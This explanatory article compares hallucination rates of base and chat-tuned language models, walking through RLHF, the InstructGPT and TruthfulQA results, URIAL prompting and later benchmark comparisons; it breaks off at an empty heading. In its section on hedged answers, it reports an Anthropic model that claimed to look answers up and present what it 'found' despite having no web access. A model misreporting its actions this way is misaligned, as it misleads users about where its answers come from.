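# Do chat-tuned language models hallucinate less than base models? What is measured and what it does not show

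## What are base models, chat-tuned models and hallucinations?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of a document across a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model. During post-training, developers train the base model further to answer users' messages. The result is a chat-tuned model, like those behind ChatGPT. Both kinds of model produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations.

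People often claim that chat-tuned models hallucinate less than the base models they come from. One way to test this is to ask both models the same questions and count the false answers, but a base model may not answer the question at all, and a chat model may decline to. Researchers also use the word "hallucination" for several different faults.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position in a training document, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that came next. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens). To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The training objective does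 not label statements as true or false, or identify which lines of text are questions that somebody wants answered.

The consequences show up in simple prompts. In January 2022, OpenAI released InstructGPT, a tuned version of its base model GPT-3. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), includes both models' responses to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT began to explain that people went to the moon. GPT-3's list is a reasonable continuation of the text, since a page with one such request probably contains others. The list also contains no false statements, so anyone counting falsehoods has to decide how to score it.

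Giving the model the start of a sentence to complete partly avoids this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, internet gambling law and notes on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped. Both outputs contain the fact, but the base model's output contains many more claims, each of which could be wrong. Counting errors per output could therefore rank the two models differently from counting errors on the question asked.

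The standard recipe for turning a base model into an assistant comes from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. As Lambert explains, developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to produce responses rather than predict users' queries.

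Next the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the estimated probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training raises this probability for the answers that people preferred. Only the difference between scores matters, so no particular score marks an answer as true.

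The last step was reinforcement learning. The model generated answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model kept the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

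How much this training favors truth depends on the people who write and rank the answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to consider whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. They prioritized helpfulness when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. If a contractor doesn't notice that a fluent answer is made up, it can earn as much reward as a true one.

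OpenAI reported in 2022 that tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data needed for pretraining, and concluded that it mostly "unlocks" abilities already present in GPT-3. Recipes have grown since, and "chat-tuned" now covers quite different kinds of training. Some developers train directly on the ranked pairs, without a separate reward model. Many add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Lambert estimates that post-training took about 5% of the total compute for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and he expects the share to keep rising.

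A chat-tuned model still predicts one token after another, so software has to give it a conversation as a single string. The software builds this string using a fixed format called a chat template, which puts special markers around each message and labels the message with a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's replies. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there until it produces the marker that closes the turn, and the software then waits for the user's next message.

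In an exercise in Lambert's book, the reader trains a small base model, OLMo 2 1B, on example conversations and prints its output for the same prompts every 50 steps. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

### What counts as a hallucination

A model can answer a question, stop in the right place, and still have made up the answer. Ouyang and colleagues published sample outputs for the question "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", which has a false premise. GPT-3 continued with another question, about what one can learn from socks, and then a mock dialogue on enlightenment. InstructGPT, the tuned model, answered that unnamed experts believe eating a sock helps the brain leave its meditative state, then added that no hard scientific evidence supports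 any of the theories. InstructGPT's output is more orderly and arguably more misleading, since few readers would take GPT-3's for information.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. This is close to everyday usage, but many measurements use narrower definitions.

A closed-domain hallucination is content in the output that is absent from the text the model was told to rely on. The typical case is a summary with a detail that the article lacks. The output is judged against the supplied text rather than the world, so a summary that adds a correct date from elsewhere contains a closed-domain hallucination, while a faithful summary of a false article contains none. What counts as a hallucination also depends on the task. In their instructions to contractors, Ouyang and colleagues object to an email reply that says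 the sender is free next weekend when nothing in the request supports it, but they allow the model to make up the context of a letter to Socrates.

An open-domain hallucination is a false claim about the world that a model makes from memory. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three popular chat models for the title of his dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

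Some open-domain errors come from falsehoods in the training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which introduces a test of 817 questions, describes these as imitative falsehoods, false answers that models give because the training text makes them likely. The paper contrasts them with ordinary errors, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 for 1241 × 123, which is wrong by a factor of about ten and was not learned from human writing. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless. The largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. The larger model fits its training text better, and the superstition is common in that text.

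Lin and colleagues therefore expected bigger base models to make fewer errors like the multiplication one and more imitative errors. The wrong birthdays do not look imitative, since there is no popular misconception about the date. So evidence that tuning suppresses common myths is only weak evidence that it reduces invented birthdays, and vice versa.

A false statement also differs from a dishonest one. A person lies by asserting something they believe to be false, so identifying a lie requires evidence about the belief as well as the statement. Ouyang and colleagues considered measuring honesty, but they would have had to compare the model's output with its "belief" about the correct output, and "since the model is a big black box ...". They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements about the world are true, using the rate of closed-domain inventions and the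 TruthfulQA questions. They conceded that these two measures capture only a small part of truthfulness.

Kalai and colleagues cite work in which a model's internal activations carry signals about whether its answers are accurate. Such a signal doesn't show that a model stated something it believed to be false. Three different birthdays in three attempts look more like guesses than like concealment of a known date. In the broken mirror example, the output alone doesn't show whether the model could have given the correct answer under another prompt. It is therefore safer to read a hallucination rate as a measure of false or unsupported statements, with no implication of deceit.

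### Correct, wrong or abstained

A model's reply to a short factual question with one right answer is either correct, wrong or an abstention, such as "I don't know". If a model gives fewer wrong answers to the same questions, it must therefore give more correct answers, abstain more often, or both. More correct answers make it a better source of information, but it can abstain more often without answering any more questions correctly.

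Common scoring rules group abstentions with either errors or correct answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so an abstention scores the same as an error. Lin and colleagues' truthfulness score instead passes any answer that avoids asserting a falsehood, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect score. They therefore score informativeness as well.

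| Outcome | Reply to the birthday question | Point under right-or-nothing grading | Truthful under TruthfulQA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right date | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | 15 June | No | No |
| Abstained | "I don't know" | No | Yes |

If tuning only turns some wrong answers into abstentions, a score that credits only correct answers stays the same, while the truthfulness score rises. Researchers who each use one of these two scores on the same models could therefore disagree about whether tuning helped, without either making a mistake.

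The three classes fit short questions best, but even some short replies are hard to classify. "Sometime in autumn" is a true reply to the birthday question but doesn't give the date, and a grader must still choose a class for it. Long replies are harder to classify because they can mix different kinds of content. InstructGPT's paragraph about socks contains both invented theories and a disclaimer, so no single label describes it. Studies of long answers generally have to split them into separate claims before grading them, or settle for an overall judgement.

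### Which models are being compared

To say that a chat-tuned model "hallucinates less" is to compare it with another model, and people often confuse two such comparisons. A researcher can compare the model with its own base model. The two share the same pretraining, so a difference in false answers comes from the tuning or from how the researcher prompted each model. A developer with a new product more often compares it with the previous chat model. Both have been tuned, and they may also differ in size, pretraining data and tuning recipe. A drop in false answers between them may be real and useful to customers without being evidence that chat tuning caused it.

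OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes both comparisons. On the company's internal factuality tests, which compared GPT-4 with older chat models (versions of ChatGPT), GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 19-point gain came from tuning.

The same document reports a much more relevant comparison, on TruthfulQA. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF. The version of the test used measures how well a model resists common misconceptions when it picks among given answers rather than writing its own. OpenAI also notes that it did not check its RLHF training data for overlap with TruthfulQA, so familiarity with the questions may account for some of the gain.

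## What did the first comparisons of base and tuned models find?

When OpenAI released InstructGPT in January 2022, it published an early comparison of a base model, GPT-3, with tuned versions of it. Contractors checked the models' responses to customers' prompts for made-up details, and the researchers ran TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. InstructGPT generally did better than GPT-3 on both, but the gains are harder to interpret than they appear from the headline figures. A version trained only to imitate example answers made up details least often.

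### Made-up details in customers' tasks

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They took test prompts only from customers of OpenAI's online service whose prompts they had not used in training. The contractors who had produced the training data also rated each test output from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it contained a hallucination.

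The researchers report hallucination rates only for closed-domain tasks, such as summarization. On these tasks, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its outputs and InstructGPT in 21%.

These closed-domain tasks were a small part of what customers wanted. The contractors sorted the prompts used for the reward model by type, and 4.2% were summarization, 2.6% were question answering from a supplied text and 1.9% were extraction. Some rewriting tasks may also count as closed-domain, but most prompts don't. Free generation, such as writing a story, made up 45.6%, and another 12.4% were open questions like "Who built the statue of liberty?", which the model has to answer from memory. The 41% and 21% figures don't include wrong answers to open questions, which are probably what most people have in mind when they complain that chatbots make things up.

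The comparison also probably favored InstructGPT, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, because customers had written the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models. When they switched to prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, the contractors' overall preferences barely changed. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. These checks are reassuring about overall preference, but a person can prefer an output that contains an invented detail. The 41% is also the rate for GPT-3 given only the customer's prompt, without the worked examples that the researchers added in another condition.

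When a whole output gets a single yes-or-no label, its length also affects the hallucination rate. If each sentence has a 4% chance of containing something made up, independently of the others, an output of *n* sentences has a 1 − 0.96^*n* chance of containing at least one invention. That is 8% for two sentences, 18% for five and 41% for thirteen. A model that learned only to stop sooner would therefore have a much lower hallucination rate, even though each sentence was just as likely to contain an invention. Base models tend to keep writing past the answer, so shorter outputs could account for some of the drop from 41% to 21%, but we can't work out how much from rates per output.

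Ouyang and colleagues also found, however, that reinforcement learning made the models worse at two standard reading tests, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP. Both are public datasets of questions about supplied passages, and SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage reduced the decline, but the resulting model, which is the one usually called "InstructGPT", still scored below GPT-3 on both datasets. The scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct but wordy answer loses points, and a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model invented more. Still, the result makes it harder to treat the fall from 41% to 21% as a general improvement in sticking to a text.

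### The model trained only on demonstrations

Besides GPT-3 and InstructGPT, OpenAI tested a model that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. In the announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI gives results for all three kinds of model, combined across the three sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
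| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Outputs appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

On these figures, supervised fine-tuning removed about four-fifths of GPT-3's hallucinations, and InstructGPT made things up more than twice as often as the model trained only on demonstrations. The 17.2% for InstructGPT doesn't match the 21% in the paper. OpenAI trained one version with pretraining text mixed in and one without, so the two figures may describe different versions, but this is a guess. With either figure, InstructGPT lost roughly 30% to 40% of the reduction that supervised fine-tuning had achieved.

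One explanation is that the reward model learned to give high scores for something other than faithfulness. The contractors put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, and a fuller answer with an invented detail can seem more helpful than a sparse one without it. The training did achieve its aim of producing answers that people preferred. In the final evaluation, contractors preferred the reinforcement learning models' outputs to the supervised model's, even though they marked more of the reinforcement learning models' outputs as containing hallucinations.

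Answer length could also explain the gap. The contractors' example answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts that the contractors wrote themselves and 88 for customers' prompts. A model that imitates them writes few sentences in which it could make something up. But in a February 2022 post about newer models' TruthfulQA results, Evans, Lin and Hilton, who created the test, observed that InstructGPT almost always gives long and complex answers. With the 4% chance per sentence assumed above, going from two sentences to five would produce a gap of this size.

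The table also doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the reinforcement learning models didn't start from the supervised model it lists. That model had gone through the example answers 16 times. The reinforcement learning models started from one that had gone through them only twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. Some of the gap between 7.8% and 17.2% might therefore come from the different starting point. I would still take the result as a warning against treating "tuning" as one thing, since two recipes applied to the same base model led to quite different hallucination rates.

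The two tuned models rank in the opposite order on TruthfulQA. The supervised model scored slightly below GPT-3, while InstructGPT scored nearly twice as high. Learning to imitate good summaries apparently did little to stop the supervised model from repeating popular myths. However, the TruthfulQA scores also have a problem.

### How large was the TruthfulQA gain?

The 2022 preprint of the InstructGPT paper describes the same improvement in two ways. In the introduction, Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often as GPT-3", but in the results section they call the improvements "small but significant". In the introduction to the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, they claim only that InstructGPT gives such answers "more often".

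The likely cause is a change in who did the grading. According to Evans and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper, released in late January 2022, used an automatic grader, a copy of GPT-3 trained to predict human ratings. On other models, this grader had agreed with people about 90% of the time on whether an answer was truthful. But preliminary results suggested that it overrated InstructGPT. InstructGPT often added caveats, which tended to accompany true answers in the grader's training data. Its long answers also mentioned many concrete facts without necessarily asserting them, which made the answers look informative.

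When people graded a random sample of InstructGPT's answers, the score was lower than in the January paper. Ouyang and colleagues later thanked Evans and Lin for pointing out that the automatic metrics had overstated the gains. The phrase "about twice as often" therefore seems to come from the automatic grading, and to have been missed when they updated the results. The announcement came out at the same time as the January paper, so its scores of 0.224 and 0.413 probably overstate the gain for the same reason.

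Whether tuning helped or hurt the smallest model appears to depend on the grader. Human raters scored the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The automatic grader rated 29% of InstructGPT's answers both truthful and informative, against 19% of GPT-3's, when both models received the questions in a plain question-and-answer format.

Among the larger models, the tuned versions did better than the base versions, even when humans graded the answers. TruthfulQA used the largest GPT-3 to help choose difficult questions, which could make GPT-3 look worse than it is. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the questions not selected this way. The tuned models still did better, but their advantage shrank by a couple of percentage points.

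Evans and colleagues also compared tuning with making the base model bigger. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model not tuned for truthfulness, improved on GPT-3 by much less than OpenAI's tuned models did. Evans and colleagues describe the gains from OpenAI's tuning as large, but this assessment also covers WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web for answers. In the original 2021 tests by Lin and colleagues, the best model was truthful on 58% of questions and people on 94%.

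### What happened when the models could decline

The researchers also ran TruthfulQA with an instruction to beware of common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Ouyang and colleagues report that the tuned models then leaned toward being truthful and uninformative rather than confidently stating a falsehood, and that GPT-3 was worse at this. Their automatic scores for the 175-billion-parameter models give a more mixed picture:

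| Model | Truthful, no instruction | Truthful and informative, no instruction | Truthful, with instruction | Truthful and informative, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with pretraining text | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

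Because the automatic grader scored InstructGPT too generously, it's safer to compare each model's results with and without the instruction than to compare different models. The clearest example is the supervised model, which answered truthfully about half the time without the instruction and 85% of the time with it. The share of its answers that were both truthful and informative fell, because it was mostly avoiding questions. Someone who saw only the truthfulness score would have thought the model had become much more knowledgeable.

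The model trained with plain reinforcement learning also became more truthful and gave fewer useful answers, but the drop in useful answers was much smaller. The version trained with pretraining text mixed in got worse on both scores, which doesn't fit the paper's general description. Evidently, tuning didn't automatically teach the models when to decline to answer.

Even without the instruction, the supervised model scored 23 points higher than GPT-3 on truthfulness, but only two points higher on the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. Most of its apparent advantage therefore came from answers that avoided falsehoods but told the reader little.

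### Hedged answers and false premises

InstructGPT also did badly on questions with false premises. When asked why people should eat socks after meditating, it gave a long answer that began by saying there was no clear answer. OpenAI had told the contractors for the final evaluation that a similar reply was bad. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject the premise, not say "It's not totally clear." Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model had this weakness because few of its training prompts contained a false premise.

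They also asked both models what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 answered that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in, because a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT answered that nobody can accurately predict the result, since it depends on the size, weight and density of the cannonball, among other factors. It then listed some likely outcomes, including the cannonball obliterating the pumpkin.

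InstructGPT's answer is clearly better, but it's evasive about a question with a fairly obvious answer. The researchers think they may have caused this by telling contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The reward model may then have learned to score hedged answers higher. This kind of training can reduce a model's false claims without improving its knowledge of the subject.

Hedged answers can also be graded as false. Evans and colleagues found that InstructGPT often gave answers of the form "It is difficult to say definitively whether X is true", followed by a list of factors. They counted such an answer as false if the factors didn't explain why the matter was hard to determine. They were more lenient with a model from the AI company Anthropic, which answered many questions by offering to look up the answer and then presenting what it had "found". The model had no web access,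 so strictly speaking every such answer was false, but they marked one as false only if it also made a specific false claim, such as quoting a page that didn't exist. A stricter grader could have given the same model a much lower score.

These examples show what the labels mean but not how common each fault was, because OpenAI picked the prompts to illustrate particular behaviors. OpenAI also notes that it had not prompted GPT-3 to answer questions.

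### Multiple-choice tests with later models

A multiple-choice test avoids some of the problems of scoring free-form answers. The model can't ramble, hedge or falsely claim to search the web, and nobody has to judge a paragraph of caveats. OpenAI's 2023 finding that GPT-4 made a large gain on TruthfulQA only after RLHF is therefore more persuasive than the automatic scores for InstructGPT.

But such a test shows the model the correct answer, so a model could do well just by learning from tuning that the skeptical option is usually right. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) warned that a problem with the original multiple-choice versions could also inflate models' scores, and they released a replacement.

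*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) later found the opposite of OpenAI's result. It tested several models before and after tuning on human preferences, asking them to choose among four or five answers to each TruthfulQA question. It used two tuning methods, one with a separate reward model and one that trains directly on the ranked answers. Accuracy fell by 25% on average across the models and methods, and supervised fine-tuning caused most of the drop.

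The 25% is probably a relative drop, for example from 40% correct to 30%. Random guessing would get 20% to 25% of the questions right, so a drop of 25 percentage points would leave any model that started below 45% doing worse than chance. The researchers also call the decrease slight in their chart caption, which fits a relative drop better.

Supervised fine-tuning had also failed to raise the TruthfulQA score in OpenAI's 2022 announcement, which makes the later result less surprising. The results differ at the reinforcement learning stage, which seems to have brought large gains for GPT-4 but didn't for the models tested in 2024. OpenAI kept GPT-4's training recipe secret, so outsiders can't check which part of it made the difference.

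## Does the gap remain when the base model is prompted well?

A good prompt removes much of the gap between base and chat-tuned models, at least when judges rate whole answers. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, a short prompt that took an hour to write closed about half of the gap in contractors' preferences. In a later test, two base models with three example answers in the prompt got higher factuality ratings than their tuned versions. In tests that check answers against a reference, tuning made some models more accurate and others less accurate.

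### Why one prompt isn't fair to both models

An elicitation is the prompt, examples, format and sampling settings that researchers use to get answers from a model. Using the same elicitation for two models usually favors one of them.

A base model given a bare question may just write more questions, as GPT-3 did with the moon landing request. It may also repeat the question, add background or answer incoherently, according to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023). The same model can also respond to one prompt in quite different ways. In an example from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a user asks what a list in some Python code is for, and GPT-3 responds with four multiple-choice options. The paper reports that GPT-3 answers this question about half of the time.

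Researchers can get a base model to answer questions by starting the prompt with several example questions and answers, so that the model continues the pattern. They also need a stopping rule, such as cutting the output where the model starts a new question, so that a grader doesn't count false claims that come after the answer. A chat-tuned model needs neither, but it does need its chat template, because its tuning may not have covered plain lists of questions and answers.

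The examples in a prompt affect how confidently the base model answers, as well as the format of its answers. If every example question gets a confident answer, the model will tend to answer every question confidently. Including an example answered with "I don't know" makes that reply more likely.

Sampling settings, mainly temperature, can change the error rate without any change to the model. Before drawing each token, the software raises every probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and six wrong answers 10% each. It answers correctly 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 73% of the time at 0.5. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the model is always right in this example, but it would always be wrong if the most probable answer were wrong.

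### A prompt that took an hour to write

To help GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers also tested it with a prefix, a fixed text with worked examples placed before the customer's prompt. According to Ouyang and colleagues, two of the researchers competed to find the best prefix, and each spent an hour with GPT-3 and came up with two. The winner was the prefix that earned GPT-3's outputs the highest score from the reward model.

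Contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time. These preferences correspond to leads of 1.7 and 0.9 points under the reward model's formula, so the prefix closed about half of the gap.

This result measures preference, not hallucination, and the researchers chose the prefix for its appeal to contractors rather than for accuracy. We can't infer from it how much the prefix would have narrowed the gap between GPT-3's 41% rate of made-up information and InstructGPT's 21%.

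The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks written as instructions, using about a million examples from each. The resulting models got lower quality ratings than the model trained on contractors' demonstrations, and about the same ratings as GPT-3 with the prefix, which took an hour of writing prompts to produce.

Ouyang and colleagues left out the prefix when they compared the models on prompts written by GPT-3 customers, because the customers had already designed those prompts to work well with GPT-3. The tuned models kept their lead, so prompting accounts for part of the preference gap, but probably not all of it.

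### Is tuning mostly a change of style?

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge from pretraining and that tuning teaches it little more than which format to use with users. Their evidence was LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model that did well in comparisons with ChatGPT after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. If they are right, a base model should be about as factual as its tuned version when both write in the same format.

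Lin, Ravichander and colleagues tested the hypothesis token by token. They had Meta's tuned model Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 78% of the time and in its top three 92% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "Here", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the tokens that the base model also ranked first included "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about its size.

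This is good evidence that the two models share most of their knowledge, but weaker evidence that they hallucinate equally often. At each token, the base model was given the tuned model's preceding words. If the tuned model's answer opens with "I'm sorry, but", the base model only has to continue the apology, so we don't learn whether it would have started one. The remaining 8% of tokens, which the base model would have been unlikely to choose, can also matter. Llama 2 7B Chat's answers averaged 247 words, so a typical answer had about 20 such tokens. One of them could determine whether the answer contains a made-up date or a statement that the model doesn't know the date.

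The researchers then tried to make base models act as assistants without tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts about 1,000 tokens of fixed text before the user's question. The text starts with instructions, adapted from those for Llama 2 Chat, that describe a helpful, polite, honest and harmless assistant. Three example questions follow, with answers in the style of ChatGPT. One question is how to get a suspect to confess without violating their rights. A typical answer restates the question, gives a numbered list and ends with a friendly summary.

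GPT-4 rated the factuality of the models' answers to 800 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.

| Base model | Base, simple template | Base, URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.14 | 4.16 | 4.26 (Llama 2 Chat) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.78 | 4.65 | 4.54 (Llama 2 Chat) |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.50 | 4.29 (Mistral Instruct) |

The prompt removed about nine-tenths of the gap for Llama 2 7B, and with it the other two base models did better than their tuned versions. Someone who had tested Llama 2 70B only with the simple template would have credited tuning with a large gain in factuality, although prompting the base model with three examples produced a larger one.

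I wouldn't rely heavily on these ratings. GPT-4 rated the answers without any reference text, so it could check facts only against what it had learned in training. Its ratings also seem to depend on style. Llama 2 7B scored 3.56 for factuality when prompted with ordinary examples that had short, plain answers, and 4.16 with URIAL. The model itself was unchanged, and the URIAL answers were more than twice as long, which gave them more room for errors. The URIAL prompt may have drawn out more accurate answers, since its instructions mention honesty, or GPT-4 may have rated the answers higher because they were more polished. Human annotators agreed with the GPT-based judgments in 88% of comparisons between pairs of answers, but they didn't check each answer claim by claim. Many of the 800 prompts also asked for creative writing, role-play or similar tasks, where there are few facts to get wrong.

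The paper includes one case in which tuning appears to have made a model less accurate. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral 7B with URIAL correctly gave the new name as Meta, while Mistral 7B Instruct said the company had not changed it. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues suggest that the tuned model overfitted its tuning data and forgot what it had learned. This single example doesn't show how often tuning has that effect.

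### Changing a few weights or all of them

Whether tuning is superficial also depends on the training method. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training base models on example answers. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers that modify their effect.

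The researchers applied both methods to several base models, including three sizes of Llama 2, and repeated the token comparison. Models tuned with LoRA mostly chose the tokens that the base model would have chosen, differing mainly at the beginnings of sentences. Full fine-tuning changed the choice of tokens throughout each sentence.

Llama 2 models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples scored higher for factuality than the same models after full fine-tuning on 326,000 examples, which changes them more. Using more examples with LoRA made little difference to any score. GPT-4 Turbo assigned the scores using the same scheme as in the URIAL tests, so these results have the same weaknesses.

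Ghosh and colleagues also tried to find out where the false statements came from. Four experts marked phrases in the models' answers that were false or unhelpful, then looked for similar material in the tuning data. They traced 87% of the marked phrases to the tuning data when the model had been fully fine-tuned, and 13.9% when it had been tuned with LoRA. In one case, a model answered a question about the longest and shortest words in English using details from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

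These percentages are shares of the phrases that the experts had already marked, so they describe where the errors came from, not how often the model hallucinates. They also depend on the experts' judgment about which training example led to which error. Automatic measures found much looser links, with keywords from the hallucinated answers matching the suspected source only 62% of the time.

The team also fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA, the thousand examples that had made tuning look superficial. Many of these are long, expert answers from online forums, and the model learned to write at length even on subjects it had little information about. It would often begin accurately and then make things up to fill out the answer. When the researchers had GPT-4 shorten the example answers and trained the model on the shorter versions, it hallucinated less and its factuality rating rose.

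Ghosh and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning increases hallucination, but they compare the factuality of two tuned models. They treat the LoRA model as a stand-in for the base model's knowledge because the two choose such similar tokens. This seems reasonable, but it isn't the same as scoring a well-prompted base model. They also leave out RLHF, which most commercial chat models have gone through.

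### The same tests for base and tuned models

When a developer releases both the base and tuned versions of a model, anyone can run the same tests on both. Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024), in *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, did this for 17 pairs of open models, using a public collection of hallucination tests. They grouped the tests into factuality (agreement with facts about the world) and faithfulness (agreement with the text or instructions in the prompt). Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

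Thirteen of the pairs use only attention, the standard design, which lets the model use every earlier token. Tuning raised the faithfulness score in 12 of these 13 pairs, by up to 13 points. It raised the factuality score in six and lowered it in seven. Factuality scores fell for all three Llama 2 models and rose slightly for both Llama 3 models. Tuning methods may have improved between the two generations, or the newer tuning data may have been more similar to the tests.

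The factuality average combines larger changes in opposite directions. For Llama 2 70B, tuning lowered the score on TriviaQA from 80 to 74 and on PopQA, which asks about less well-known subjects, from 32 to 13. It raised the score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 45 to 53. So the tuned model was better at avoiding popular myths but worse at producing specific facts. Early tests of GPT-3 had already suggested that these are different skills.

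The lower scores on TriviaQA and PopQA don't necessarily mean that the tuned model invents more. Both tests require an exact match with a reference answer, so the tuned model loses a point whether it gives a wrong name, declines to answer or puts the right name in the wrong format. The researchers also put eight worked examples before each TriviaQA question, which is the kind of help a base model needs. If the tuned model received those examples without its chat template, the test favored the base model.

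The gains in "faithfulness" also need caution, because a model can make a large gain without making up less when it writes from a source. Tuning raised Llama 3 8B's faithfulness score by 10 points. Nearly half of the increase came from two tests of following instructions, one of which asks the model to end a well-known proverb in an unusual way. Almost all of the rest came from three tests of detecting hallucinations in a given text. The model's summarization score fell slightly, as it did for most models, although that score measures word overlap with a reference summary and is a poor guide to invented details.

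The other four pairs use recurrent layers, which compress the earlier text into a running summary of fixed size. Tuning lowered the faithfulness score slightly for three of them and by 7 points for the fourth. Because these models differ in other ways too, the researchers built their own versions of Llama 3 8B and tuned them all on the same data. Tuning raised faithfulness by 4.3 points when they had reset and retrained a quarter of the attention layers, but by only 0.2 points when they had replaced those layers with recurrent ones. The benefit of tuning therefore depended on the base model's design.

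### A newer comparison points both ways

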